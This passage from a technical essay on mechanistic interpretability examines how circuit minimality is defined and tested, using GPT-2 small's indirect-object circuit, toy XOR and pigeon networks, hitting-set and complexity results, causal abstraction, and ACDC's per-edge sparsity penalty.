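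The naive circuit's faithfulness gap is only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, which has 13 more heads. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the naive circuit would be the better explanation.

The naive circuit does much worse on completeness. If K is the three Name Movers, removing K leaves the naive circuit with no heads that write the answer, while the full model still has its backups and performs almost as well as before. Wang and colleagues also removed other classes of heads and random sets, and the model often performed much better than the naive circuit. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model in these tests.

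The circuit includes the backups for completeness, so the minimality test has to be loose enough to accept them. If the test allowed only an empty K, a fully dormant backup would fail it, and a circuit with redundant parts could not be both complete and minimal. Choosing K freely removes the conflict formally, but a researcher who wants a small circuit still faces it, because completeness requires the heads they would drop first.

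The larger circuit isn't complete either. Wang and colleagues also built sets K with a greedy search. At each step they drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one that changed the circuit's score most. They ran the search ten times and kept the five sets for which the circuit and the model disagreed most. The largest disagreement was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. One of the sets contained only four heads: a Negative Name Mover, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. The naive circuit had similarly large disagreements under this search, so the additional 13 heads bring the circuit closer to the model under the knockouts that researchers would naturally try, but not under the worst ones.

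The original indirect-object circuit passed the completeness check when one class of heads was removed at a time, but failed the greedy check, where the sets mixed heads from several classes. This is a reason for caution about studies that test only whole classes, such as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), which follows the circuit as the model is trained further.

A later test also suggests that something is missing. In a comment on the companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, one of the original researchers describes applying causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. This is stricter than keeping the 26 heads and removing the rest, because it also tests whether each head gets its information from the sources shown in the circuit diagram. With the MLP layers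 free to act on every path, the logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. A version that allowed fewer paths recovered 22%.

### Are dormant backups superfluous?

Niels and Iván point out that a circuit can do well on completeness only if it includes all the backups. They call this a design decision that one can argue for or against.

The case for leaving out the backup heads is that a head that contributes nothing until others fail doesn't explain why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" when nobody interfered with it. The naive circuit's gap of 0.1 supports this view, since its 13 heads include no backups and still come close to the model's normal performance. Wang and colleagues also say that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, and all five heads that fail the 5% bar are backups.

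A test that doesn't use K supports the same conclusion. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed one connection at a time from the otherwise intact circuit, and the indirect-object circuit failed their version of minimality. They could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. This shows that the circuit contains parts that normal performance doesn't require, but not that the backups in particular are dispensable, because they tested connections instead of heads.

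The argument for keeping the backups is that they affect how the model responds to changes. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the model from completing these sentences and deletes the three Name Movers. If the explanation listed only the naive circuit, the engineer would expect this to work, but the model still completes the sentences with almost the same logit difference. By Woodward's revised standard, the backups belong in the explanation because they are part of how the outcome depends on its causes.

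It is also hard to be sure a backup is dormant. F is an average over sentences from 15 templates, so a head could do nothing on most of them and matter on a few. In the comments on the companion post, the authors say that the model may use somewhat different circuits for different templates, or for objects with different meanings, and that they didn't investigate this. Some backups also have a slight effect in the intact model, which counts against treating them as completely idle.

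Whether a dormant backup is superfluous therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A backup that really is dormant on ordinary sentences makes no difference to the model's answers on them, so it is irrelevant to explaining why the model gave those answers. Leaving it out is a mistake, though, if the explanation is meant to show which parts of the model can produce the answer. *Bigram Subnetworks*, for example, aimed to find one small working subnetwork to which researchers could add other circuits, so it had no need to include redundant parameters that could do the same job.

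Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a head passes the minimality test whether it matters in the intact circuit or only after a dozen others have been removed. The K listed beside each head shows which case applies, but the total of 26 heads counts both kinds alike.

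## Weaker and stronger definitions of a minimal circuit

Wang and colleagues keep a node in the circuit if removing it changes performance after some set of other nodes has been removed. Other definitions use a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, such as a gap of at most 0.2 from the full model. Under these definitions, a circuit is minimal if it passes the test and removing nodes would make it fail.

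Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions. A faithful circuit is:

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one node whose removal makes it unfaithful;
- locally minimal if removing any single node makes it unfaithful;
- subset-minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is faithful;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer nodes.

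Each notion implies the ones above it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proposed the weakest because circuits that satisfy it are easy to find.

### Six nodes that compute x₂

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four notions with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes read the inputs. The network combines their outputs by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so two equal outputs cancel.

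| Node | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | Always 0 |

The whole network outputs x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ contributes nothing. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

The circuit {v₁} is cardinally minimal, since one node is enough. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal. It outputs x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂, which is x₂, and neither node can do this alone. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is only locally minimal. Removing any one of its nodes changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful.

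The full set of six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because v₆ can go without any effect. (Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a circuit that meets no stricter notion. This is a slip, since removing any one of those five nodes changes the output.)

Of the network's 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful. A faithful circuit either contains v₁ and has both nodes or neither from each cancelling pair, or it lacks v₁ and has exactly one node from each pair. In both cases, v₆ can be in or out.

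| Notion | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 |
| Locally minimal | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 |

Quasi-minimality excludes none of the faithful circuits here. A circuit with one node that matters would still be quasi-minimal if we added a hundred more nodes like v₆. Local minimality rules out circuits with idle nodes but allows pairs that cancel. Subset-minimality also rules out cancelling pairs, but it allows {v₂, v₄}, which uses two nodes to do what v₁ does alone.

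### Where the indirect-object criterion fits

In the XOR network, the same eight faithful circuits pass both Wang and colleagues' minimality test and the test for local minimality. The two tests give different results when a network has redundant parts. The earlier circuit with two parallel chains joined by OR passes Wang and colleagues' test, but it isn't even quasi-minimal, because no single removal breaks it.

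Conversely, the six-node XOR circuit is quasi-minimal but fails Wang and colleagues' test, because v₆ scores zero after every possible knockout. Neither criterion therefore implies the other. Their test is weaker than local minimality, because a node whose removal makes the intact circuit unfaithful passes with K empty, provided that losing faithfulness means a large enough change in performance.

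The circuit with both chains is not minimal under any of the four definitions, so these definitions conflict with completeness in a redundant network. Wang and colleagues' test would have the same conflict if K always had to be empty.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, use a criterion close to local minimality. They studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes an equation to fit it, and looked for the components that make it write a particular operator, such as sine. They knock out everything outside the circuit, then knock out each remaining component in turn. For the circuit to count as minimal, each of these single knockouts must leave performance at least a set distance from the full model's. Two components that can stand in for each other would both fail.

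### When adding nodes never does harm

The simplest way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole network and go through its nodes one at a time, dropping each node whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. If we do this in the XOR network, going from v₆ back to v₁, we drop only v₆. Removing any of the other five nodes on its own changes the output, so repeating the process removes nothing more, and we end with five nodes even though a one-node circuit is also faithful.

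The search gets stuck because removing one node can make a circuit unfaithful, and removing another can then make it faithful again. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding nodes to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which rules this out. The XOR test isn't monotonic, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. The usual test on the indirect-object task isn't monotonic either. The naive circuit is closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit that contains it, so with a limit of 0.2 the naive circuit would pass and the 26-head circuit would fail.

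If the test is monotonic, a single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and pick a node that is in C but not in C′. The search kept this node because removing it made the circuit at that point unfaithful. But that circuit still contained all of C′ without the node, so by monotonicity it was faithful, which is a contradiction.

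Hadad and colleagues prove that one demanding test is monotonic. To pass, a circuit must match the model on every input in a continuous region, for every set of values the excluded nodes take on inputs from a region at least as large. Adding a node to the circuit restores its true value, which was already among the replacements the test covered, so the larger circuit also passes.

The proof assumes that any values one group of nodes can take can occur together with any values another group can take. This is a strong assumption, because nodes that read the same inputs tend to vary together. In the XOR network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal. If we let every excluded node vary independently, the test becomes monotonic, but {v₁} fails it because v₂ and v₃ no longer reliably cancel. The smallest faithful circuit then has five nodes, v₁ to v₅. The stricter test therefore makes the search reliable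 here, but only by treating the cancelling pairs as necessary.

### Blocking sets and the number of checks

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit. For monotonic tests, Hadad and colleagues connect the smallest, or cardinally minimal, circuit to the minimum hitting set problem in computer science. They define a blocking set as a group of nodes such that no circuit is faithful if it leaves out all of them. Under these tests, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one node from every blocking set, so the cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest set of nodes that meets this condition.

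For example, suppose a network succeeds if node a works and at least one of b and c works. Both {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. The smallest sets that include a member of each blocking set are {a, b} and {a, c}, and these are the smallest faithful circuits.

In practice, their algorithm collects only the blocking sets up to some size and solves the hitting-set problem for those. The solution can't have more nodes than the smallest faithful circuit, so if it is faithful, it is the smallest one.

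The procedures differ greatly in how many faithfulness checks they require. The last column below gives this count for a network with 144 nodes, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

| Procedure | What it finds | Checks for n nodes | Checks for 144 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 8 |
| One pass of removals | A subset-minimal circuit, if the test is monotonic | n | 144 |
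| Repeated passes until nothing changes | A locally minimal circuit | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 10,440 |
| Hitting sets, using blocking sets of up to three nodes | A lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit | Up to about n³/6 | Up to about 500,000 |
| Trying every circuit | A cardinally minimal circuit | 2ⁿ | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

Binary search needs few checks because it looks for only one important node. It puts the nodes in a list and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, it removes more nodes, and if not, it puts some back. It stops when removing the next node in the list would break the circuit. In the XOR network, starting the list from v₆ gives {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but starting from v₁ returns the whole network, because removing v₁ alone breaks it.

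### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small vision networks. The nodes were single neurons in the MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, and convolutional filters in the other three. Each circuit had to explain the network's behaviour on a batch of only three images.

They ran the one-pass search with two kinds of check. The first compared the circuit with the network on only the three images. The second used a verifier, a program that can prove that the circuit stays within a set tolerance of the network for every small change to those images. They then used the verifier to see how many circuits from the first search were robust, meaning that they also stayed within the tolerance for all those changes.

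| Network | Ordinary search: mean size | Ordinary search: robust circuits | Certified search: mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters |

Every circuit from the certified search is robust by construction. For the digits, these circuits had about three more neurons and took an average of 612 seconds each to find, instead of 0.3.

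In the digit experiment, whether a neuron counted as unnecessary depended heavily on the inputs. On average, about four neurons appeared only in the certified circuit. The ordinary search had dropped them because they made too little difference on three particular images, but the circuit needed them when the pixels changed slightly. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes five times as large, the certified circuit grew to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. The ordinary circuit stayed at 12.6 because its check used only the original images.

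A stricter check doesn't always lead to a larger circuit. A separate experiment varied the replacement values instead of the images. The digit circuits had 20.0 neurons on average when the excluded neurons were set to zero, 19.2 when they were set to their means, and 17.0 when the verifier covered every value they could take on nearby images. This may be because zeros and means can fall outside the neurons' normal range, so the circuit needs extra neurons to compensate.

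The hitting-set experiments used single digit images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than the calculated lower limit, as the theory requires. Some circuits from the one-pass search matched the limit exactly, which proves they are the smallest possible. This kind of proof is so far practical only for small networks, because verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

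### How hard it is to find a minimal circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied how the difficulty of these searches grows with network size. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, treated each neuron as a node, and mostly used zero as the replacement value. They use "minimal" to mean subset-minimal.

Finding a minimal circuit with at most a given number of neurons is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to match the network on a single input. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Approximation is also hard, since under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a faithful circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

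Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues leave open the intermediate question of how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. If the test is monotonic, one pass of removals is enough to find one. Hadad and colleagues' monotonic test therefore needs fewer checks, but each check requires proving a claim about infinitely many inputs, which is NP-hard in general.

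These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far counts against it. They apply their analysis to the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, which tests components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect. This search runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why automated searches can return circuits with parts that researchers can later remove.

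### Comparing an edge with random edges

The definitions so far need a cut-off for how much change counts as breaking a circuit. To avoid choosing one by hand, Shi and colleagues compare the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with that of removing an edge that is probably irrelevant.

For an edge e in a circuit C, they define the effect of removal as

δ(e, C) = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|

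where s is the score on a single example, such as the logit difference. Wang and colleagues average the scores over all examples first and then take the absolute difference. An edge that helps on half the sentences and does equal harm on the rest would score zero by their measure, but Shi and colleagues' measure would register it.

To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant edge, they add a random path from the input to the output that contains at least one edge not already in the circuit. They then remove one of the new edges and record the effect. They did this 10,000 times for the indirect-object circuit.

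The null hypothesis is that the edge under test matters more than at least 90% of these random edges:

P(δ(edge under test) > δ(random edge)) > 0.9

The test presumes that every edge is necessary until there is strong evidence against it, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the data reject this hypothesis for even one edge, that edge is unnecessary and the circuit fails. A circuit can have hundreds of edges, and some would fail by chance, so Shi and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by the number of edges tested.

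They applied the test to six circuits. Two were in transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance, and both passed. Two circuits from small trained transformers also passed. One completes repeated text, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the other predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

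The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed. One was the indirect-object circuit. The other, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, could lose about half of its edges with little effect. The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit went up and down as more edges were removed, so this test isn't monotonic either.

The size of the effect an edge needs to pass the test varies from model to model. The Python circuit passed, but Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of its edges without affecting its faithfulness. Random edges in that small model have almost no effect, so even a tiny effect can be larger than that of 90% of them. In GPT-2 small, where random edges have larger effects, the same effect might not be enough. Like any test without K, this one can also classify an edge as unnecessary when another edge compensates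 for its removal.

### Several minimal circuits in one network

None of these definitions guarantees a unique minimal circuit. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁} and the four pairs that take one node from {v₂, v₃} and one from {v₄, v₅}. Some of these circuits share no nodes. {v₁} has the fewest nodes, but in other networks several circuits can tie for the fewest. In the network that needs a and either b or c, both {a, b} and {a, c} are cardinally minimal.

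Completeness doesn't distinguish between the five XOR circuits, because every faithful circuit in this network is also complete. Removing a set of nodes K from any faithful circuit changes its output in the same way as removing K from the whole network, since XOR adds each node's contribution independently of the others. Eight circuits, ranging from one node to five, meet all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria.

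The same problem arises in trained networks small enough to check every possible subcircuit. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR, contains several subcircuits that give the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these don't contain one another. Choosing the one with the fewest edges doesn't always settle on a single subcircuit, because two can tie for the fewest.

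*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two rival circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. A model's circuit is non-unique if any two different circuits are faithful, but the stronger form of non-uniqueness also requires their overlap to be small. The distinction is useful because adding one idle edge to a faithful circuit produces a second faithful circuit that is hardly a rival explanation.

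One response is to report only the nodes that all minimal circuits share. Adolfi and colleagues call these necessary, since removing them would disable every faithful circuit. This is informative in the network with a, b and c, where the only shared node is a, but the XOR network has no shared nodes. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting minimal circuits is intractable too, so researchers cannot easily find out how many alternatives a circuit has.

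### One fixed list of nodes

All these definitions compare circuits drawn from a single list of nodes the researcher has already chosen. Subset-minimality compares a circuit with the smaller circuits inside it, and cardinal minimality compares it with every other circuit from the list.

A circuit is cardinally minimal only relative to the list of components it is drawn from. If one researcher divides a network into attention heads and another divides it into neurons, both could find a cardinally minimal circuit. The definition can't be used to judge whether an explanation with 20 heads is better or worse than one with 900 neurons.

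Cardinal minimality, like Wang and colleagues' test, does not depend on how the remaining nodes are described. The circuit {v₁} is cardinally minimal whether we say that v₁ copies x₂ or list its output for each of the four possible inputs.

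## What happens to minimality when nodes are split or merged

Dividing the same network into different nodes can make a passing circuit fail the minimality test or a failing one pass.

### Two nodes that cancel

Niels and Iván describe a network in which node A does the whole task. A second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the network's output is the sum of all three. The constants cancel, so the sum equals A's output. Performance F is 1 if the sum is right and 0 if it is wrong. A knocked-out node outputs zero.

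The circuit {A, −1, +1} passes the minimality test. Removing either constant leaves the other uncancelled, so the sum is off by one and F falls from 1 to 0. Removing A also reduces F to 0. Each node therefore has a minimality score of 1 even when K, the set of nodes knocked out beforehand, is empty. The circuit is also faithful and complete, but {A} alone is faithful and complete too.

Now suppose we draw the two constants as a single node, O, which always outputs zero. Removing O doesn't change F, whether or not A is present, so the circuit {A, O} isn't minimal. The superfluous part is the same in both cases, but the test detects it only under the coarser description. Niels and Iván consider this backwards, since dividing a network more finely should reveal more removable parts.

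The example works only if the replacement value is zero. Replacing a constant with its mean, or with its value on another input, changes nothing, so both constants would fail the test. But the problem returns if the cancelling outputs vary between inputs. If one node outputs z and another outputs −z, replacing one of them with its mean leaves an error on most inputs.

Niels and Iván recommend scoring groups of nodes as well as single ones. Subset-minimality, as Hadad and colleagues define it, has this effect. It rejects both {A, −1, +1} and {A, O} because each contains the faithful circuit {A}. Other researchers rule out the problem by assumption. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026), for example, assumes that the paths from a network's variables to the more abstract ones don't cancel.

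Niels and Iván also try to show the reverse, that a finer description can make a minimal circuit non-minimal. They add a node Σ that sums the two constants before the output node adds the result to A. Removing Σ takes out both constants at once and leaves the right answer, so Σ looks unnecessary. (The post calls the full circuit "minimal" at this point, but its argument requires "not minimal".)

This argument works only if K is empty. If we knock out −1 first, the sum is off by one and F is 0. Knocking out Σ as well removes the stray +1 and brings F back to 1. So Σ has a score of 1 when K is {−1}, and the four-node circuit passes Wang and colleagues' test although it isn't locally minimal.

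A node with one working part and one idle part is a better example. The whole node passes, but if we draw its parts as separate nodes, the idle part fails for every K.

### Splitting a node that matters

The cancelling pair can go as a whole. Needless precision is harder to remove because it belongs to a node that the circuit needs.

Suppose that a circuit C passes the minimality test and contains a node v. We redraw v as several parts, v₁ to vₘ, and call the new circuit C′. Assume three things:

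1. Together, the parts pass on exactly what v passed on.
2. Knocking out all the parts has the same effect as knocking out v.
3. Each part makes a large enough difference to performance after some set K has been removed.

The first assumption means that C′ performs exactly as C did. The full network hasn't changed either, so the faithfulness gap is the same.

The second means that every other node still passes. If a node passed with a set K that included v, we can replace v in K with all of its parts and get the same score.

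The third means that the parts pass the test too. C′ is therefore minimal and as faithful as C, but it has m − 1 more nodes. The test checks whether each part is necessary, but does not compare the parts with the single node they came from.

For example, imagine a network that behaves like Yablo's pigeon and pecks only at red targets. It sees eight shades equally often, numbered 0 to 7, and shades 4 to 7 are red. Node v outputs the number of the shade, and the network pecks if that number is at least 4. F is the share of targets the network responds to correctly, which is 1 when the network is intact. If we set v to zero, the network never pecks and is right only about the four shades that aren't red, so F falls to 0.5. Node v therefore has a minimality score of 0.5 and passes.

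We can redraw v as two nodes, p and q, that each output half of v's output. If we remove either one, the total is at most 3.5 and the network never pecks. So p and q each score 0.5, the same as v. The circuit {p, q} passes Wang and colleagues' test, and it is even cardinally minimal, because neither p nor q is faithful alone. But the network uses only their sum, so the distinction between them doesn't affect when it pecks.

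We could also split v into 1,000 equal parts. Removing one part lowers the total for shade 4 to 3.996, just below the threshold, so the network gets one shade in eight wrong. Each of the 1,000 nodes therefore has a score of 0.125. An attention head's output in GPT-2 small is also a sum, with one contribution from each of the head's 64 internal coordinates. We could redraw the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit as 1,664 nodes without changing what the model computes, although some of those nodes might fail the test.

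### When the assumptions hold

The first assumption holds whenever the split only redescribes the same node. It can fail if the parts only approximate the node, as learned features usually do. Any drop in faithfulness then comes from the approximation error, not from the larger number of nodes.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on the kind of knockout. If the parts' outputs add up to v's output, it holds for zero and mean knockouts, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. With resampling, it holds only if all the parts take their values from the same input. If p took its value from shade 7 and q from shade 0, the total would be 3.5, which v never outputs.

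The assumption can also fail if the parts multiply each other, as a head's attention weights multiply the vectors it reads, because the mean of a product generally differs from the product of the means. Even then, the scores of other nodes can change only in tests where K includes v.

The third assumption is the most likely to fail. If removing v changes performance by an amount s, removing its m parts one after another must produce the same total change. At least one of these steps must therefore change performance by s/m or more, so at least one part makes some difference. The others may have no effect, or an effect too small to pass a study's threshold.

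The argument leaves out completeness, which is harder to satisfy with finer nodes. The finer circuit C′ has to match the model when we remove p and keep q, a knockout that wasn't possible when v was a single node. If a head outside the circuit compensates for losing p alone, C′ could fail completeness even though C passed. But the remedy is to add that head, which makes the explanation longer.

Someone might also argue that the split is useful, because {p, q} shows what would happen if only q failed. As with the backup heads, whether this detail is worth having depends on what the explanation is for, and the minimality test gives the same result either way.

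### Splitting a node to find the part that matters

Researchers often split nodes to discard detail. An attention head may do several jobs, only one of which matters to the task, and a study that treats each head as a single node has to keep or remove all its jobs together. On this view, finer nodes should reduce superfluous detail.

The pigeon network shows how this can work. We can write the number of each shade in binary, with one node for each digit. Node b₂ contributes 4 or 0, b₁ contributes 2 or 0, and b₀ contributes 1 or 0. Shade 5, for example, is 4 + 0 + 1. Every red shade includes the 4, and no other shade does.

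Removing b₁ or b₀ never changes whether the total reaches 4, whatever else we remove first, so both nodes fail the minimality test. The circuit shrinks to {b₂}, which encodes only whether the target is red.

This is an improvement, but it depends on how we divided v. The binary division happens to put the needless detail in two nodes of its own, and the test can remove them because they are irrelevant. Dividing v into halves doesn't separate the detail.

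| Division of v | Nodes that pass | What they transmit |
|---|---|---|
| One node | v | The exact shade |
| Two equal halves | p and q | The exact shade, in each half |
| Three binary digits | b₂ | Whether the target is red |

All three circuits are faithful and minimal. The circuits {v} and {b₂} also have the same number of nodes, so counting nodes can't distinguish "the exact shade" from "red". A researcher who prefers {b₂} needs another reason, such as evidence that the pigeon treats all reds alike.

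In a trained network, a useful division can be hard to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. An obvious algorithm first decides whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers. Researchers couldn't find these intermediate answers in any group of neurons, because the network had spread them across overlapping groups. The answers could be found only after rotating the coordinates used to describe the neurons' activity.

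Similarly, a researcher commenting on a comparison of interpretability methods by Erik, a researcher on the Alignment Forum, says there is no reason to think that heads are the right units. The commenter's group often splits a head's output into several subspaces. Minimality can test the resulting nodes, but it doesn't help to choose the split.

### Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself

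Causal abstraction is a stricter test of fidelity that compares a network with a simpler model, checking their internal workings as well as their outputs. It might seem able to penalize superfluous detail where minimality can't.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network L and the simpler model H as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that determine their values. Every variable in H stands for a group of one or more variables in L. The groups don't overlap, and some variables in L may not belong to any group. A map τ translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables.

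H is an exact abstraction of L if intervening on L and then translating the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on H:

τ(result of L after i) = result of H after ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on L, and ω(i) is its counterpart in H. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a hand-built network that does the task with two pairs of symbols, each 0 or 1. For the first pair, one neuron is active if the first symbol is larger, and another is active if the second is larger. The simpler model replaces the two neurons with one variable, which records whether the symbols match. This drops the information about which symbol is larger, because the task doesn't need it.

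The minimality test would keep that information. If we set either neuron to zero, the network classifies some unequal pairs as equal, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% when all 16 inputs are equally common. Both neurons are therefore necessary, even though the network doesn't need to distinguish between the two kinds of unequal pair.

Causal abstraction allows us to drop the distinction but doesn't require it. Suppose H is a copy of L, so each variable stands for itself and the map leaves every value unchanged. Both sides of the equation are then the result of L after i, so the equation always holds and the network is a perfect abstraction of itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly observe in *Evaluating Explanations* that, without a simplicity requirement, the network itself could serve as the causal model.

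Approximate abstraction measures how far H's predictions are from the translated results, for example on average over many interventions. This doesn't solve the problem, because a copy of the network has zero error and no simpler model can have a lower error.

Geiger and colleagues show that any translation from L to H can be broken into three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of the same variable. They illustrate the last with Yablo's bird, merging crimson and scarlet into the single value "red". Merging values removes needless precision directly, but an exact abstraction doesn't have to use any of the three operations.

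Causal scrubbing has the same limitation, because it only swaps a node's outputs between inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If the exact shade matters in the explanation, we can only swap outputs between inputs with the same shade, and the explanation passes trivially.

Erik describes the extreme case, an explanation in which every node is included and all of its information matters. Causal scrubbing always accepts this explanation because the explanation allows no replacements that could prove it wrong. The method can therefore show that an explanation is too coarse, but not that it is too fine.

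More recent methods also leave the level of detail to the researcher. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides statistical guarantees about how well a simpler model matches a network under interventions, but it takes the simpler model and the maps between the two as given.

The explanation with the highest fidelity can even be the wrong one. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with a special rule for that pair matches the network perfectly. They suggest that the simple algorithm might still explain more, partly because simple algorithms may better predict what the network will do in new cases. The simple algorithm also lets us describe the exception as a mistake.

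### The whole network as one node

At the other extreme, we can merge every component into a single node. The resulting circuit is the whole network, which is always a faithful and complete circuit of itself.

If the whole network is merged into one node, the circuit made of that node is minimal as long as the task requires running the network. For GPT-2 small, the average logit difference is 3.56 with the node and should be about 0 without it, because the output would carry no information about the names. The node's minimality score is therefore close to 3.56, far above the score of any single head. The circuit is also cardinally minimal, because the only smaller circuit is empty.

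The one-node circuit explains only that GPT-2 small answered "Mary" because it processed the sentence. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that a causal model with two variables, an input and an output, can represent any behaviour. The one-node circuit is an explanation of this kind, so it can describe what the network does with perfect accuracy without explaining how the network does it.

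Minimality therefore faces a version of the dilemma that Franklin-Hall raised for Woodward's account, which either gives no basis for choosing between levels of detail or favours an almost empty explanation. If we apply minimality separately to each list of nodes, the one-node circuit, a circuit of heads and a circuit with thousands of smaller nodes can all count as minimal. If we compare circuits across lists and prefer the one with the fewest nodes, no circuit can rank above the one-node circuit.

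The comparison is imperfect because Franklin-Hall's argument concerns merging the values of a cause, while the one-node circuit merges separate components. Interventionists therefore have a reason to reject the one-node circuit, just as they would prefer the engine parts to the pedal in her car example. But this is a reason to add detail, so we can't use it to decide when to stop splitting nodes.

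Part of the difficulty is that counting nodes ignores how much each node contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this criticism of parsimony, which they define as the number of entities in an explanation. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very complex entity counts the same as a simple one. They contrast parsimony with conciseness, the amount of information needed to state the explanation.

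A measure of information can distinguish circuits that have the same number of nodes. Recording which of the eight shades the pigeon saw takes three bits, while recording whether the shade was red takes one. The one-node account of GPT-2 small would also stop looking simple if we had to describe what happens inside the node.

Some evidence suggests that this helps in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into learned features, with only a few active at once. Researchers usually judge these explanations partly by the number of active features. Replacing that count with description length helped avoid unwanted splitting of one feature into several. But description length depends on the background knowledge we assume. If the reader already has a word for "red", the coarse description is short, whereas an arbitrary set of four shades would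 take longer to specify.

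## What sparsity penalties in automated circuit discovery charge for

Minimality tests a finished circuit, while automated circuit discovery builds the preference for small circuits into the search through a sparsity penalty on each part the circuit keeps. The kinds of superfluous detail this discourages depend on what it penalizes, which may be edges, neurons, information or the complexity of the network's weights.

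### ACDC and the price of an edge

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, but it shows how a penalty works in a simple form. It needs a graph of the network, a set of task sentences, a corrupted version of each sentence that lacks the information the task requires, and a threshold τ. The search has four steps:

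1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and visit its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge that enters the current node, temporarily replace the signal on that edge with its value on the corrupted sentence.
3. Measure how much further the circuit's predictions have moved from the full model's.
4. If the distance has grown by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

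The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the circuit gives every possible next token the same probability as the full model does, and otherwise positive. If D(H) is the divergence of a circuit H, ACDC deletes an edge e when

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

This makes τ a price per edge. Suppose we give every circuit a total cost:

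total cost = D(H) + τ × (number of edges in H)

Deleting an edge saves τ but may increase the divergence. ACDC deletes the edge exactly when the total cost falls.

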